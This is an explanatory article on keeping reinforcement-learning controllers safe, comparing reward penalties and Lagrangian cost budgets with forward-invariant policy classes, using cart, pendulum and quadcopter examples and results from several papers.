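# Keeping a learning controller safe: forward-invariant policy classes and reward penalties

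## Policies, safe sets and forward invariance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher over time. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) list backgammon, job-shop scheduling, elevator dispatching and option pricing among the problems on which the method had done well. A bad trial does little harm in a board game, but on a drone or a car it can wreck the machine or injure someone.

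Designers can keep a learning controller safe in two broad ways. They can subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does something unsafe, or they can let it choose only among control rules they have proved will keep the system inside a safe region. A region is forward invariant if the system, once inside, never leaves it.

### The learner

At each step, the learner observes the system's state, the numbers that describe its current condition (for a cart on a track, position and velocity). The learner picks an action, the system moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, a number that grades the step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the policy class is the set of all policies the learner can express. A learner that may apply any force between −10 and 10 has a much larger policy class than one that may only choose between full left and full right.

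The learner's aim is a sum. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, look for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first decision, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. They set it to 0.99 for their quadcopter (a drone with four rotors), so a reward 100 decisions ahead carries a weight of about 0.37. Perkins and Barto count costs instead of rewards and look for the lowest total, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

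At the start the learner does not know which actions earn the most reward, so it has to explore by trying some that look poor by its current estimates. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. The learner estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. With probability ε it takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. Perkins and Barto used ε = 0.1 in their pendulum experiments. At that rate, a learner that makes ten decisions a second acts at random about once a second, however good its estimates have become. Tsai and colleagues lowered ε from 0.10 to 0.01 during training, which makes random actions rarer but does not eliminate them.

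Because of these random actions, safety during learning is a separate problem from the safety of the finished policy. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, require every intermediate policy to be safe and do not let the designer avoid a violation by halting the run just before it happens. Once the designer stops the learning and fixes the policy, exploration can do no more harm, but Perkins and Barto warn that it can be hard or even impossible to determine whether the fixed policy is safe in every situation it can meet.

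Keeping a system safe during training does not guarantee that the trained policy is safe, or vice versa. A policy trained in a simulator may crash ten thousand times without doing harm and still be safe when training ends. Yang and colleagues accept that a faithful simulator removes the need for safe exploration, but they add that robotics and autonomous driving rarely have one. Conversely, training on the real machine can finish without an accident and still produce a policy that fails in some state it never visited during training. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, notes more generally that a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next, unless someone has proved that it cannot.

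### A cart that is safe now and lost a moment later

A cart on a straight track is enough to show what such a proof has to cover. The cart has position p and velocity v, and the controller pushes it with a force u. Its equations of motion are

p' = v, v' = u

where the prime means rate of change over time and the cart has mass 1, so that force equals acceleration. The designer declares the cart safe when |p| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 2. These states form the safe set, a box in the plane of position and velocity. One can picture walls just beyond p = 1 and p = −1.

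At p = 1 and v = 1, the cart meets both conditions, so it is safe, but it is at the edge of the safe set and moving outward. Under a constant force u, its position after a short time t is 1 + t + ut²/2. The force affects only the t² term, so the t term is larger at first. Even with a braking force of 1,000, the cart is outside the safe set for the next two thousandths of a second. Kim uses the same equations with a cart heading for a wall at the speed of light, but any outward speed gives the same result.

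A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some choice of input can always keep the system inside. The safe box is not control-invariant because of states like p = 1, v = 1. If the controller could push with unlimited force, the only failing states would lie on two edges of the box, p = 1 with the cart moving right and p = −1 with it moving left. Real motors have limited force, so some states inside the box fail too. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on mobile robots, gives the example of a car heading for a wall at high speed, which can be several metres away and already certain to hit it. Roboticists call such states inevitable collision states.

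For the cart, we can calculate exactly which states the controller can keep safe. Under full braking with a force limit of u_max, a cart at speed v stops after travelling v²/(2u_max). The controller can keep it safe only if this distance is at most 1 − p when the cart is moving right, or 1 + p when it is moving left. With u_max = 1, a cart at p = 0.5 and v = 1 stops at the edge. A cart at p = 0 and v = 1.5 needs a distance of 1.125 to stop but has only 1. The states in the box that meet this condition form the largest control-invariant set inside it, and a stronger motor makes that set larger.

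Few systems are this easy. Even for the cart's equations, in a slightly different box with |v| ≤ 1, *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) gives polynomial approximations that contain the largest set, so they can also include states from which no control keeps the cart in the box. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes computing the largest set exactly as difficult for nonlinear systems with limited inputs, a class that includes most machines of interest.

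Authors define "safe set" differently. Kim reserves the term for a control-invariant set and calls the states that meet the designer's conditions "instantaneously safe". *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses "safe set" for all states that meet the conditions, as in the cart example here.

### Two feedback laws for the cart

So far nobody has told the cart how to push. A feedback law is a fixed formula that computes the force from the current state. Consider two of them:

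- soft: u = −p − 2v
- stiff: u = −4p − 4v

Each law acts like a spring with a damper. The term in p pulls the cart toward the middle of the track, and the term in v brakes it. If nothing else pushes the cart, either law brings it to rest at p = 0, and the stiff law does so about twice as fast.

Solving the equations of motion for three starting states gives the largest position that the cart reaches under each law:

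| Start | Safe at the start? | Largest p, soft law | Largest p, stiff law |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, v = 0.8 | yes | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| p = 0.8, v = 1.2 | yes | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| p = 1, v = 1 | yes | 1.21 | 1.07 |

From p = 0.8 and v = 1.2, the soft law brakes too gently and the cart runs past 1, while the stiff law stops it in time. To handle such cases, Hao and colleagues define each policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy never leads to a violation.

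Forward invariance is likewise a property of a set and a law together. A set is forward invariant under a given law if the system, started anywhere in the set, stays there for all future time. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a report on flight tests with a modified F-16, contrasts this with control invariance, which applies when the system's input is still open and requires only that a suitable law exist. A set that is forward invariant under some law is therefore also control invariant, provided that the motor can deliver the forces the law prescribes.

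Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the control law. The disc p² + v² ≤ 1, which lies inside the safe box, is forward invariant under the soft law because p² + v² never increases. Under the stiff law, a cart released at rest from p = 1 speeds up so sharply that half a second later it has p = 0.74 and v = −0.74, and p² + v² has risen to 1.08. The cart has left the disc, though it is still well within the safe box. The ellipse 4p² + v² ≤ 4, which just touches all four sides of the box, is forward invariant under the stiff law but not under the soft law. The state p = 0.8, v = 1.2 lies on the edge of the ellipse, and from there the soft law takes the cart out of both the ellipse and the safe box.

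### Choosing between laws instead of forces

Suppose the learner makes ten decisions a second. Usually, each decision sets a force, say u = 3, that stays constant for a tenth of a second whatever the cart does. A learner that chooses between control laws instead picks "soft" or "stiff", and the chosen law keeps computing the force from the cart's current state until the next decision. A policy then assigns one of the two laws to every state.

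The change does not alter the learning algorithm, which still uses states, actions and rewards, estimates which action is best, and explores. However, the learner can now apply far fewer forces to the cart in any one state. At p = 0.5 and v = 0, it can apply only the soft law's force of −0.5 or the stiff law's force of −2. It cannot push the cart toward the nearer wall from there, even when exploring, because it explores by choosing a random law instead of a random force. Where 3p + 2v = 0, the two laws give the same force, so the choice makes no difference until the cart leaves that state.

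Perkins and Barto set up their pendulum this way, with each action committing it to one control law for one second or until it reached the goal. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a quadcopter, whose learner picks a set of gains instead of commanding thrust and torque directly. Gains are the multipliers in a feedback law, such as the 1 and 2 of the soft law and the 4 and 4 of the stiff one. Control engineers have long used the term gain scheduling for changing them during operation. A finite collection of feedback laws is called a library.

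### The two designs

In the penalty design, the learner keeps its full range of actions and the designer changes the reward. For the cart, the designer might set the reward at −p² per decision, to encourage staying near the middle, and subtract a further 10 whenever the cart is outside the safe box at a decision. The learner may still push the cart toward the wall at p = 0.9. If it does, the subtraction lowers its estimate for that action in that state, and the action becomes less likely. The designer needs a way to recognise an unsafe state but no model of how the cart moves. Many variants exist. Kim describes penalties on a warning condition that can fail before the system reaches an unsafe state, and Hao and colleagues describe methods that adjust the weight of the safety term as learning proceeds. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on the rewards that unsafe behaviour can earn.

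In the restricted design, the designer leaves safety out of the reward and narrows the policy class instead. This requires a nominal model, meaning equations of motion that the designer assumes to be true. The designer uses the model to choose a library of laws and a certified set inside the safe set, and to prove that the system never leaves the certified set, whichever laws the learner picks. The proof comes before any learning and has to cover random picks, since exploration will produce them. Perkins and Barto built their learners on this principle in 2002, and Tsai and colleagues applied it to the quadcopter in April 2026 and again in September. The reward in their September paper has terms for tracking error, tilt, control effort and frequent switching between laws, but none for safety. If the cart's library holds both soft and stiff, the designer needs a certified set inside the safe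 box that the cart cannot leave under either law or any sequence of the two, and neither the disc nor the ellipse meets that requirement.

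## Safety penalties in the reward and what they guarantee

With a reward of −p² per decision, the cart gains little by going near the edge of its box, and a penalty of 10 may well be enough to keep it inside. If the designer rewarded it for reaching a point beyond the edge, the reward might outweigh the penalty. A designer who relies on penalties needs to know how large they have to be, and whether a large enough penalty exists.

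### Fixed penalties, adjusted penalties and cost budgets

A fixed penalty, such as the cart's 10, stays the same throughout training. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, a paper on safe control of humanoid robots, describe a version that grows with the violation. Instead of the reward r, the learner receives

r − β max(h, 0)

where h is a number that is positive in unsafe states and β is a weight. For the cart's position limit, h could be |p| − 1, so a cart at p = 1.2 would lose 0.2β per decision. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small weight can permit violations and a large one can make the policy too cautious.

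The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. The designer defines a cost c, for example 1 for each decision outside the box and 0 otherwise, and sets a budget d for the total. The learner maximises r − λc, and the training program changes the weight λ after each batch of runs. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the usual rule, which sets the new weight to

max(0, λ + η(J − d))

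where J is the average total cost of the batch and η is a step size. If the runs cost 3 on average against a budget of 1, and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2. When the runs cost less than the budget, the weight falls.

Researchers call the underlying problem a constrained Markov decision process. It has the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning, plus the cost cₜ at each step t and the budget d. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected discounted cost, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, is at most d.

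A limit on this average is much weaker than a limit that holds at every moment. Suppose the budget is 1 and there is no discounting. One cart controller leaves the box for a single decision in every run. Another stays inside in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 100 decisions outside in the remaining run. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both meet the constraint, even if a wall stands just beyond the edge and every excursion ends in a crash. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a violation 500 decisions into the run counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

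A budget of zero closes the gap. Since costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero.

### The threshold theorem

The strongest theoretical case for penalties concerns this zero budget. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when a learner that is only penalized for failure ends up with the same policy as one that must never fail. The paper considers deterministic systems with bounded rewards, where each run ends at failure.

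A state is viable if some controller can avoid failure from it forever. The cart's viable states form the largest control-invariant set in the box. Failure is certain from any other state, and the theorem's main assumption is that it happens within a fixed number of steps, T_f, whatever the controller does. The cart meets this assumption when its controller acts ten times a second with a force limit of 1. Its speed is at most 2, so full braking would stop it within two seconds. From a nonviable state, it reaches the edge before full braking could stop it, so T_f is about 20 steps.

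Other systems have no upper bound on the time to failure once failure is unavoidable. Take x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1. Once x is above 1, no input can stop it from growing, but the closer it starts to 1, the longer it can stay nearby, without limit. Massiani and colleagues exclude continuous-time models with Lipschitz equations of motion, in which the rate of change never jumps between neighbouring states. Control engineers routinely use such models, but Massiani and colleagues argue that the models often predict unbounded times to failure that nobody observes in practice.

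Under the assumption, a controller that starts in a doomed state can collect only a limited reward before it fails and incurs the penalty. Discounting shrinks the penalty by at most a factor of γ to the power T_f, so raising the penalty lowers the value of every doomed state without limit. A controller that stays in viable states never incurs the penalty, so raising it leaves that controller's value unchanged. At some finite penalty, which the paper writes p*, stepping from a viable state into a doomed one therefore becomes worse than any step that stays viable.

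For any penalty above p*, every optimal policy is safe from every viable state and earns as much as any safe policy can. The optimal policy therefore keeps the system safe throughout the largest control-invariant set, whereas designers who prove safety in advance can usually certify only part of that set.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that the learner can earn at most 1 per step, that the safe option earns 0, and that γ = 0.99. One wrong step brings a reward of 1 per step for T steps and then failure. The discounted reward is

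1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

and a penalty P that arrives T steps later has a discounted weight of γ^T × P. The mistake stops paying once the penalty outweighs the reward, which requires

P > (γ^(−T) − 1)/(1 − γ) = 100 × (0.99^(−T) − 1)

| Steps from mistake to failure | Time at ten decisions a second | Discount factor on the penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 seconds | 0.82 | 22 |
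| 100 | 10 seconds | 0.37 | 173 |
| 500 | 50 seconds | 0.0066 | about 15,100 |

The general formula of Massiani and colleagues gives a penalty of 174 for a delay of 100 steps, because it also allows for a reward in the step in which the system fails. The penalty needed grows exponentially with the delay, and for long delays it doubles with every further 69 steps. If one doomed state leads to another, the paper's advice is to penalise the first. But to do that, a designer has to know which states are doomed before anything visibly goes wrong.

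The threshold is higher still when the wrong step only sometimes leads to failure. Suppose that it leads to failure 100 steps later with probability 0.01, and that otherwise the learner earns 1 per step for ever, worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Failure would end the reward after step 100, a loss of 36.6, or 0.366 on average, so the wrong step is worth 99.634 in expected reward. The expected penalty is 0.01 × γ^100 × P, or 0.00366P, so P must exceed about 27,200. At a probability of 0.001, P must exceed about 273,000. The threshold keeps rising as the probability falls, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every probability.

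The theorem allows no randomness, so it does not cover this case. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems with disturbances, provided that there are states from which a controller can avoid failure under any possible disturbance. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to make the resulting controller worse at its task.

The threshold also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues worked it out for a model satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the reward was 1 for resting at the target position and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough, because a satellite on its way to failure could not collect any reward. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the target at any speed, it could collect reward on its way to a crash, and they needed a penalty of 111. A third version subtracted reward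 for high speed and thruster use. Staying in safe states could then lower the total reward, and they needed a penalty of at least 136. Engineers often add intermediate rewards like these to speed up learning.

The theorem does not hold for risk budgets above zero, and the paper gives a small counterexample. One action keeps the system safe and earns nothing, and the other earns 1 and leads to failure. With γ = 0.1 and a risk budget of 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1. No penalty makes that policy the only optimal one for the learner. If the penalty is below 10, the optimal policy always takes the risky action, and if it is above 10, the optimal policy never does. At exactly 10, all mixtures of the two actions score the same, so the learner may settle on one that always fails.

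### Learners that stay random on purpose

Many current algorithms use entropy-regularised learning, which adds a bonus to the reward proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy divides probability among the actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis of penalties to this kind of learning, for systems with finitely many states and actions.

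When the reward includes an entropy bonus, no finite penalty is large enough to rule out unsafe actions. The optimal policy gives every action some probability, and the penalty can only make the probability of an unsafe one small. Suppose a state offers one safe and one unsafe action, and the safe one is worth Δ more. The policy then picks the unsafe action with probability 1/(1 + e^(Δ/α)), where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 1 and Δ = 5, this is 0.67%, so a learner that faced this choice ten times a second would take the unsafe action about once every 15 seconds. With Δ = 10, it would do so about once every 37 minutes.

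Two weaker results still hold. A large enough penalty brings the solution as close as the designer likes to the solution of the problem that forbids failure. Above a finite penalty threshold, the most probable action in each state is the same in both problems, so after training the designer can run a policy that always takes that action. The paper's experiments suggest that such a policy also tolerates disturbed actions better, because the entropy bonus draws it away from states where few safe actions remain. None of this helps during training, when the learner still samples from the full policy.

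### Getting to the optimum

Both papers by Massiani and colleagues describe the optimal policy, and the 2021 paper states that it does not address learning safely. A learner starts far from the optimum. In the basic design, it has to fail to learn what to avoid, because it has no evidence of where the penalty applies until it fails. Even a learner with perfect estimates would fail if it explored at random. When the cart is at the boundary of its viable states, one push in the wrong direction makes failure unavoidable, and the size of the penalty has no effect on a push chosen at random.

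The example with a failure probability of 0.01 shows how many failures learning can take. At the threshold penalty, the risky step is worth 100 with probability 0.99 and about −9,900 with probability 0.01, which averages to zero. A single trial has a standard deviation of about 1,000, so a learner that simply averages its results needs about 10,000 trials to estimate the average to within 10 (one standard error). About 100 of those trials end in failure. There is also a 37% chance that the first 100 trials contain no failure, in which case the risky step appears to be worth 100.

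Designers can reduce this harm by training in an accurate simulator or by penalising an early warning sign. The sign has to be reliable, though, and that usually requires some model of how the system moves.

In theory, a penalty above the threshold can be arbitrarily large, but Massiani and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that a very large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble. They suggest using the smallest penalty that suffices. The Lagrangian method is meant to find the right weight automatically, but Belouadah and colleagues say it responds with a lag. The weight is still low when violations begin and stays high for too long after it has risen, so the learner swings between unsafe and overcautious behaviour. In *CSPO*, they try to reduce these swings by adding a correction whenever the policy exceeds its budget.

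The theorem's proof treats the values of viable and doomed states as independent, so a penalty can lower the values of doomed states without changing those of viable ones. A neural network represents all of these values with the same parameters, so lowering its estimates for doomed states can also change its estimates for viable ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety with neural networks. Since nearly all large applications use them, this seems a more serious gap than the one about Lipschitz models.

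### A penalty against an override

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) compared a Lagrangian learner with one that has a separate program to override its unsafe actions. They used three simulated machines: an inverted pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. At each decision, the learner chose a control input and how long to hold it. It received a higher reward for holding inputs longer, because fewer updates save communication and computing.

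Both learners used the same warning, which went off when a linear approximation of the machine's motion predicted that its tilt at the next decision would exceed a limit (9.6° for the quadcopter). In the override design, the program then replaced the learner's action with one from a feedback law computed in advance, and held it for the shortest allowed time. A mechanism that checks and replaces actions in this way is called a safety filter. The Lagrangian learner kept its action but received a reward penalty, whose weight rose when warnings exceeded a budget of 0.01.

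Haroon and colleagues trained each design three times per machine and ran 100 test episodes after each training run. They counted every time step in which the actual tilt exceeded the limit as a hard violation. The "best checkpoint" is the saved version with the highest average reward per step.

| Machine | Lagrangian, best checkpoint | Lagrangian, final model | Override, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
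| Pendulum | 7.95% | 43.49% | 0 |
| Cart and pole | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0 |
| Quadcopter | 35.40% | 59.35% | 0 |

The Lagrangian learner violated the constraint and still did worse than the override learner, as its best checkpoints held their inputs for 21 to 52% less time. Its results also varied widely. For the final pendulum models, the violation rate had a standard deviation of 48.55 percentage points across the three training runs. Haroon and colleagues attribute this variation to the weight, which did not enforce the constraint consistently across runs.

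These differences are large, but the comparison is narrower than it looks in the table. The violations occurred in tests after training, so they do not show how often either learner failed while it was learning. A hard violation is also not a crash, since the quadcopter's episodes ended at a tilt of only 30°. The override learner was penalized too, losing 100 whenever the override stepped in and 1,000 when a violation ended the episode, so the experiment does not compare training with and without penalties. It also does not test a restricted class of policies, because the learner could still propose any action.

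Haroon and colleagues say that the zeros hold by construction, but they prove only that the backup law does not increase a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity, in the linear approximation. They acknowledge that the tilt can still grow for a while as that quantity falls, and that the proof alone does not cover the real, nonlinear motion. The zero for tilt therefore rests partly on the experiments.

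The results were different on a fourth machine, a quadcopter that moves in all three dimensions. There, a Lagrangian learner with an entropy-regularised algorithm had no hard violations and did about as well as the override learner. The proof about the backup law fails on this machine at the chosen update interval, and the override never stepped in during the tests. The override learner therefore kept the quadcopter upright through what it had learned, probably with the help of the penalties. Haroon and colleagues credit the Lagrangian learner's success to the entropy bonus, which kept it away from the limit. The poor results on the planar quadcopter may therefore be due as much to the learning algorithm as to the Lagrangian method.

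Experiments by Haroon and colleagues also offer some evidence that large, rare penalties are hard to learn from. On the pendulum, PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from recent experience, reached an average holding time of about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 seconds for an algorithm that stores and reuses old experience. The researchers think this is because the large penalties are rare, and an algorithm that stores experience can reuse the few bad episodes it has seen.

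### Safety budgets in industrial planning

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from outside robotics, supports the same conclusion. It contains nine planning problems, such as scheduling a chemical plant, running power generators and managing stock in a supply chain. The paper tests eight safe-learning algorithms, most of which use Lagrangian weights or penalties, each with a cost budget of 25. The most successful, a Lagrangian algorithm called TRPOLag, met the budget in five environments. Two others met it in only one.

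The algorithms missed a budget that could be met, since conventional optimisation software can solve the deterministic versions of these problems while respecting every constraint. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the structure of the problems. A small change in an action can start a different task or break a limit several periods later, so the learner receives abrupt and delayed signals.

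Violations during training followed the same pattern. In a problem about blending raw materials, the costs of some algorithms rose and fell from one stage of training to the next, and in the two chemical scheduling problems costs fell slowly for all of them. Costs in training also did not reliably predict costs afterwards. In the maintenance problem, two algorithms had average costs in evaluation that differed from those at the end of training by more than 100 and by more than 30%. Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that methods based on penalties, or on correcting actions afterwards, "cannot guarantee feasibility". Their costs combine several kinds of breach, however, so they are not counts of accidents.

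### The case for penalties

The main argument for penalties is that they require only a way to recognise failure, not a model of the system. For a machine like the humanoid of Zhang and colleagues, which has 29 degrees of freedom and makes and breaks contact with the ground, it may not be feasible to write equations good enough for a proof. A designer who required a proof might therefore be unable to use a learning controller at all.

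The threshold theorem supports using a penalty because it shows that a sufficient one exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the penalty a designer chooses is sufficient. Calculating the threshold p* requires the longest time to failure, the best reward available on the way there, and the lowest value that a viable state can have. Massiani and colleagues admit that these numbers are often hard to obtain. A designer without a model can guess high, but large penalties cause learning problems.

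Penalties also work with ordinary learning algorithms and add little computation. Belouadah and colleagues criticise existing Lagrangian methods but agree that the general approach scales well to large neural networks. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on simulated robots in which penalty methods outperformed an algorithm designed specifically for constrained problems and found controllers that met their constraints. These are good reasons to try penalties where a failed run wastes only computer time.

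Some constraints apply to averages. A delivery company, for example, may care about a drone's total energy use or motor wear over a month, where no single moment counts as a failure. A budget expresses this directly, while a rule for every moment would forbid harmless peaks. Lagrangian methods are the natural choice here, although the counterexample with the risk budget of 0.01 shows that the right weight alone does not make the learner settle on the right policy.

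The choice between fixed and adjusted penalties also comes up in training language models with human feedback, where developers want helpful answers and a limit on harmful ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the Lagrangian weight with a fixed penalty, on the grounds that the optimum satisfies the safety constraint if the penalty is large enough. As with the cart, this does not guarantee that training reaches the optimum.

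## How a class of policies can be safe as a whole

The restricted design relies on a proof instead of a penalty. The proof has to cover many policies, since even two laws and 1,000 states give 2^1000 ways to assign a law to each state. But the designer can check single steps instead of whole policies.

### The one-step condition

Let X be a set of states and A the set of actions the learner may choose from. Write F(x, a) for the state at the next decision if the learner takes action a in state x. In their April paper, Tsai and colleagues require that

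F(x, a) ∈ X for every x in X and every a in A

In words, every available action, taken in any state of X, leads to a state in X.

Every policy in the class then keeps the system in X, by induction. If the system is in X at some decision, the policy picks an action from A, and by the condition the next state is also in X. So if the system starts in X, it is in X at every later decision.

This argument doesn't depend on how the policy picks its actions. It holds if the policy picks at random, is half trained, or was trained with a sign error that rewarded the cart for approaching the wall. It also holds if someone chooses the actions to try to crash the cart. If the outcome of an action is partly random, the condition has to hold for every possible next state.

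The condition is also necessary. If some action took the system from a state in X to a state outside X, the class would contain a policy that takes that action in that state, and the system would leave X under that policy.

Control invariance requires only that *some* action keep the system in the set, whereas here *every* action must. For example, with a force limit of 1, the state p = 0.5, v = 1 belongs to the cart's largest control-invariant set, but a learner that may choose any force can leave the box from there.

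A library that does meet the condition is easy to build for the cart. Take the laws u = −p − cv, with the damping c equal to 0, 1 or 2 (the last is the soft law). Under any of them, p² + v² changes at the rate

2pv + 2vu = −2cv²

which is never positive. The cart therefore cannot leave the disc p² + v² ≤ 1, whichever law the learner picks and however often it changes its mind. This also settles what happens between decisions. The one-step condition alone would allow the cart to leave X and return within the same tenth of a second, so a designer who works with continuous motion has to rule that out separately, as Tsai and colleagues do in their September paper.

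A learner that always picks c = 0 never brakes. If the cart is released at rest from p = 1, it swings between the two ends of the track forever, so it stays safe but never completes its task. A designer usually also wants some assurance that the system will reach its goal.

### Perkins and Barto's two theorems

Proofs of this kind for a whole class of learners go back at least to *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000), which limited a learner's choices so that it would reach its target during learning as well as after. Perkins and Barto developed this work into the 2002 paper. They trace one ingredient to a 1960 survey by Kalman and Bertram, who pointed out that a system can descend on a Lyapunov function in more than one way, which leaves the designer free to optimise something else. Perkins and Barto's contribution was to give that freedom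 to a learner whose behaviour nobody can predict.

The 2002 paper defines five properties that a controlled system may have with respect to a set of states T:

- Remain in T: if the system starts in T, it never leaves.
- Reach T: the system enters T at some time, from any start.
- Reach and remain in T: from some time on, the system is always in T.
- Infinite time in T: the system may leave T but always comes back.
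- Converge to T: the distance to T shrinks to zero.

Each property can hold for certain or with probability 1. Remaining in T is called forward invariance. Under the soft law, the cart remains in the disc and converges to the middle of the track without ever reaching it.

Theorem 1 limits the number of steps the system can take to reach T. Let L be a function of the state that is positive everywhere outside T, and let Δ > 0 be a fixed amount. Suppose that from every state outside T, every available action either brings the system into T or lowers L by at least Δ. Then a system that starts in state s enters T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up.

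If L(s) = 7.3 and Δ = 0.5, the system reaches T within 15 steps. If it were still outside T after 15 steps, L would have fallen by at least 7.5 and would be negative, which is impossible outside T. Δ has to be fixed because a function that falls by 1, then by 1/2, then by 1/4, and so on, can keep falling forever without losing more than 2 in total. Safety comes from the fact that, on its way to T, the system stays among the states where L is no higher than at the start. The theorem does not establish that the system stays in T afterwards, which takes a separate argument about the actions available inside T.

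Random disturbances often make guaranteed descent impossible, but Theorem 2 has a weaker requirement. L must have an upper bound U outside T, and at every step the learner must pick a helpful action with probability at least q. An action is helpful if, with probability at least p, it brings the system into T or lowers L by Δ. Under these conditions, the system reaches T with probability 1. Call a step successful if it enters T or lowers L by Δ, and let n be U/Δ rounded up. Then n successful steps in a row always bring the system into T, and any block of n steps is all successful with probability at least (pq)^n. The probability of not reaching T in m consecutive blocks is therefore at most (1 − (pq)^n)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

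Theorem 2 gives a much weaker guarantee than the deadline in Theorem 1. With n = 5, Theorem 1 guarantees arrival within five steps. With the same n and pq = 0.1, the proof of Theorem 2 guarantees only a 1 in 100,000 chance of arrival per block, so it takes about 350,000 steps to guarantee a 50% chance of having arrived. Theorem 2 also allows L to rise in the meantime, so it does not keep the system in any smaller region.

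Perkins and colleagues had already described a compromise in 2000. A fixed controller that always lowers L takes over at random moments, and the learner acts the rest of the time but may not raise L. The ban on raising L is enough for safety, and the fixed controller provides the decreases needed for progress. Suppose ten steps of the fixed controller are enough to reach the goal and it acts half of the time. The system then arrives after 20 steps on average, even if the learner contributes nothing. If the learner may raise L, in the worst case it undoes all progress whenever it acts. The fixed controller then needs ten turns in a row, which takes 2,046 steps on average.

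### Four control problems

Perkins and Barto tested their approach in simulation on a pendulum and a robot arm, each with and without random disturbances. They compared learners that used the same algorithm but chose from different sets of control laws. After each round of learning, they tested the learners with exploration switched off, and they repeated every experiment 25 times.

The pendulum starts hanging down and has to reach a nearly upright, nearly motionless position as fast as possible. Its motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the controller has to swing it back and forth. The natural Lyapunov function comes from the pendulum's mechanical energy, which is 0 hanging at rest and 2 upright at rest. Energy changes at a rate equal to the angular velocity times the torque, so pushing in the direction of motion always raises it. Once the energy is 2, the controller can switch the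 motor off and the pendulum will coast to the top.

From this, Perkins and Barto built two laws that push in the direction of motion, one with full torque and one with half. They added a correction near the positions where the torque would only balance gravity and the pendulum could get stuck. If L is 2 minus the energy, each law lowers L by at least a fixed amount every second, so Theorem 1 applies. Some other learners could choose constant torque to the left or right as well as these laws, and others could choose only constant torque. The last learner in the table below had no rule for coasting and used a standard balancing law near the top.

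| Laws available | First 10 tests that reached the goal | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising laws | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| The same two and constant torque | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torque only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torque and balancing law, no coasting | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

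The restricted learner was the only one that never timed out, and after training it was also faster than the full-torque law alone, which takes 24.83 seconds. The learner in the second row could use both energy-raising laws, but it could also choose alternatives, and some of its tests never reached the goal. The guarantee therefore depended on excluding those alternatives as well as including well-designed laws.

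The learner in the second row was certain to arrive eventually only while it explored, because its random actions sometimes selected an energy-raising law, which is all Theorem 2 requires. Perkins and Barto set q to the exploration rate, 0.1, but a random action selects one of the two helpful laws only half the time, so 0.05 would be safer. Either value leads to the same conclusion. In practice, the learner did far better than the theorem guarantees, since its longest learning trial took 80.9 seconds.

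The restriction also made the learner 12% slower than the freest one by the end of training. The pendulum moves slowly and gains little energy when it changes direction, so a controller can save time by pushing against the motion just before the turn to finish it sooner, but both energy-raising laws rule that out.

With random disturbances, the task was to keep the pendulum within about 30 degrees of upright for as much of 999 seconds as possible. The disturbances are Gaussian, so arbitrarily large pushes can occur and no controller can guarantee that the pendulum stays up. They also ensure that it returns with probability 1 under any controller. Perkins and Barto call this guarantee very weak, and it held for both learners they compared. The restricted learner chose among three control laws that differed only near upright, since all three brought the pendulum back in the same way. The other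 learner chose among three constant torques everywhere. In the first test, the pendulum spent 468 seconds away from upright with the restricted learner and 922 with the other. Over the last 100 tests the averages were 193 and 203, so the restriction did not measurably worsen final performance on this task.

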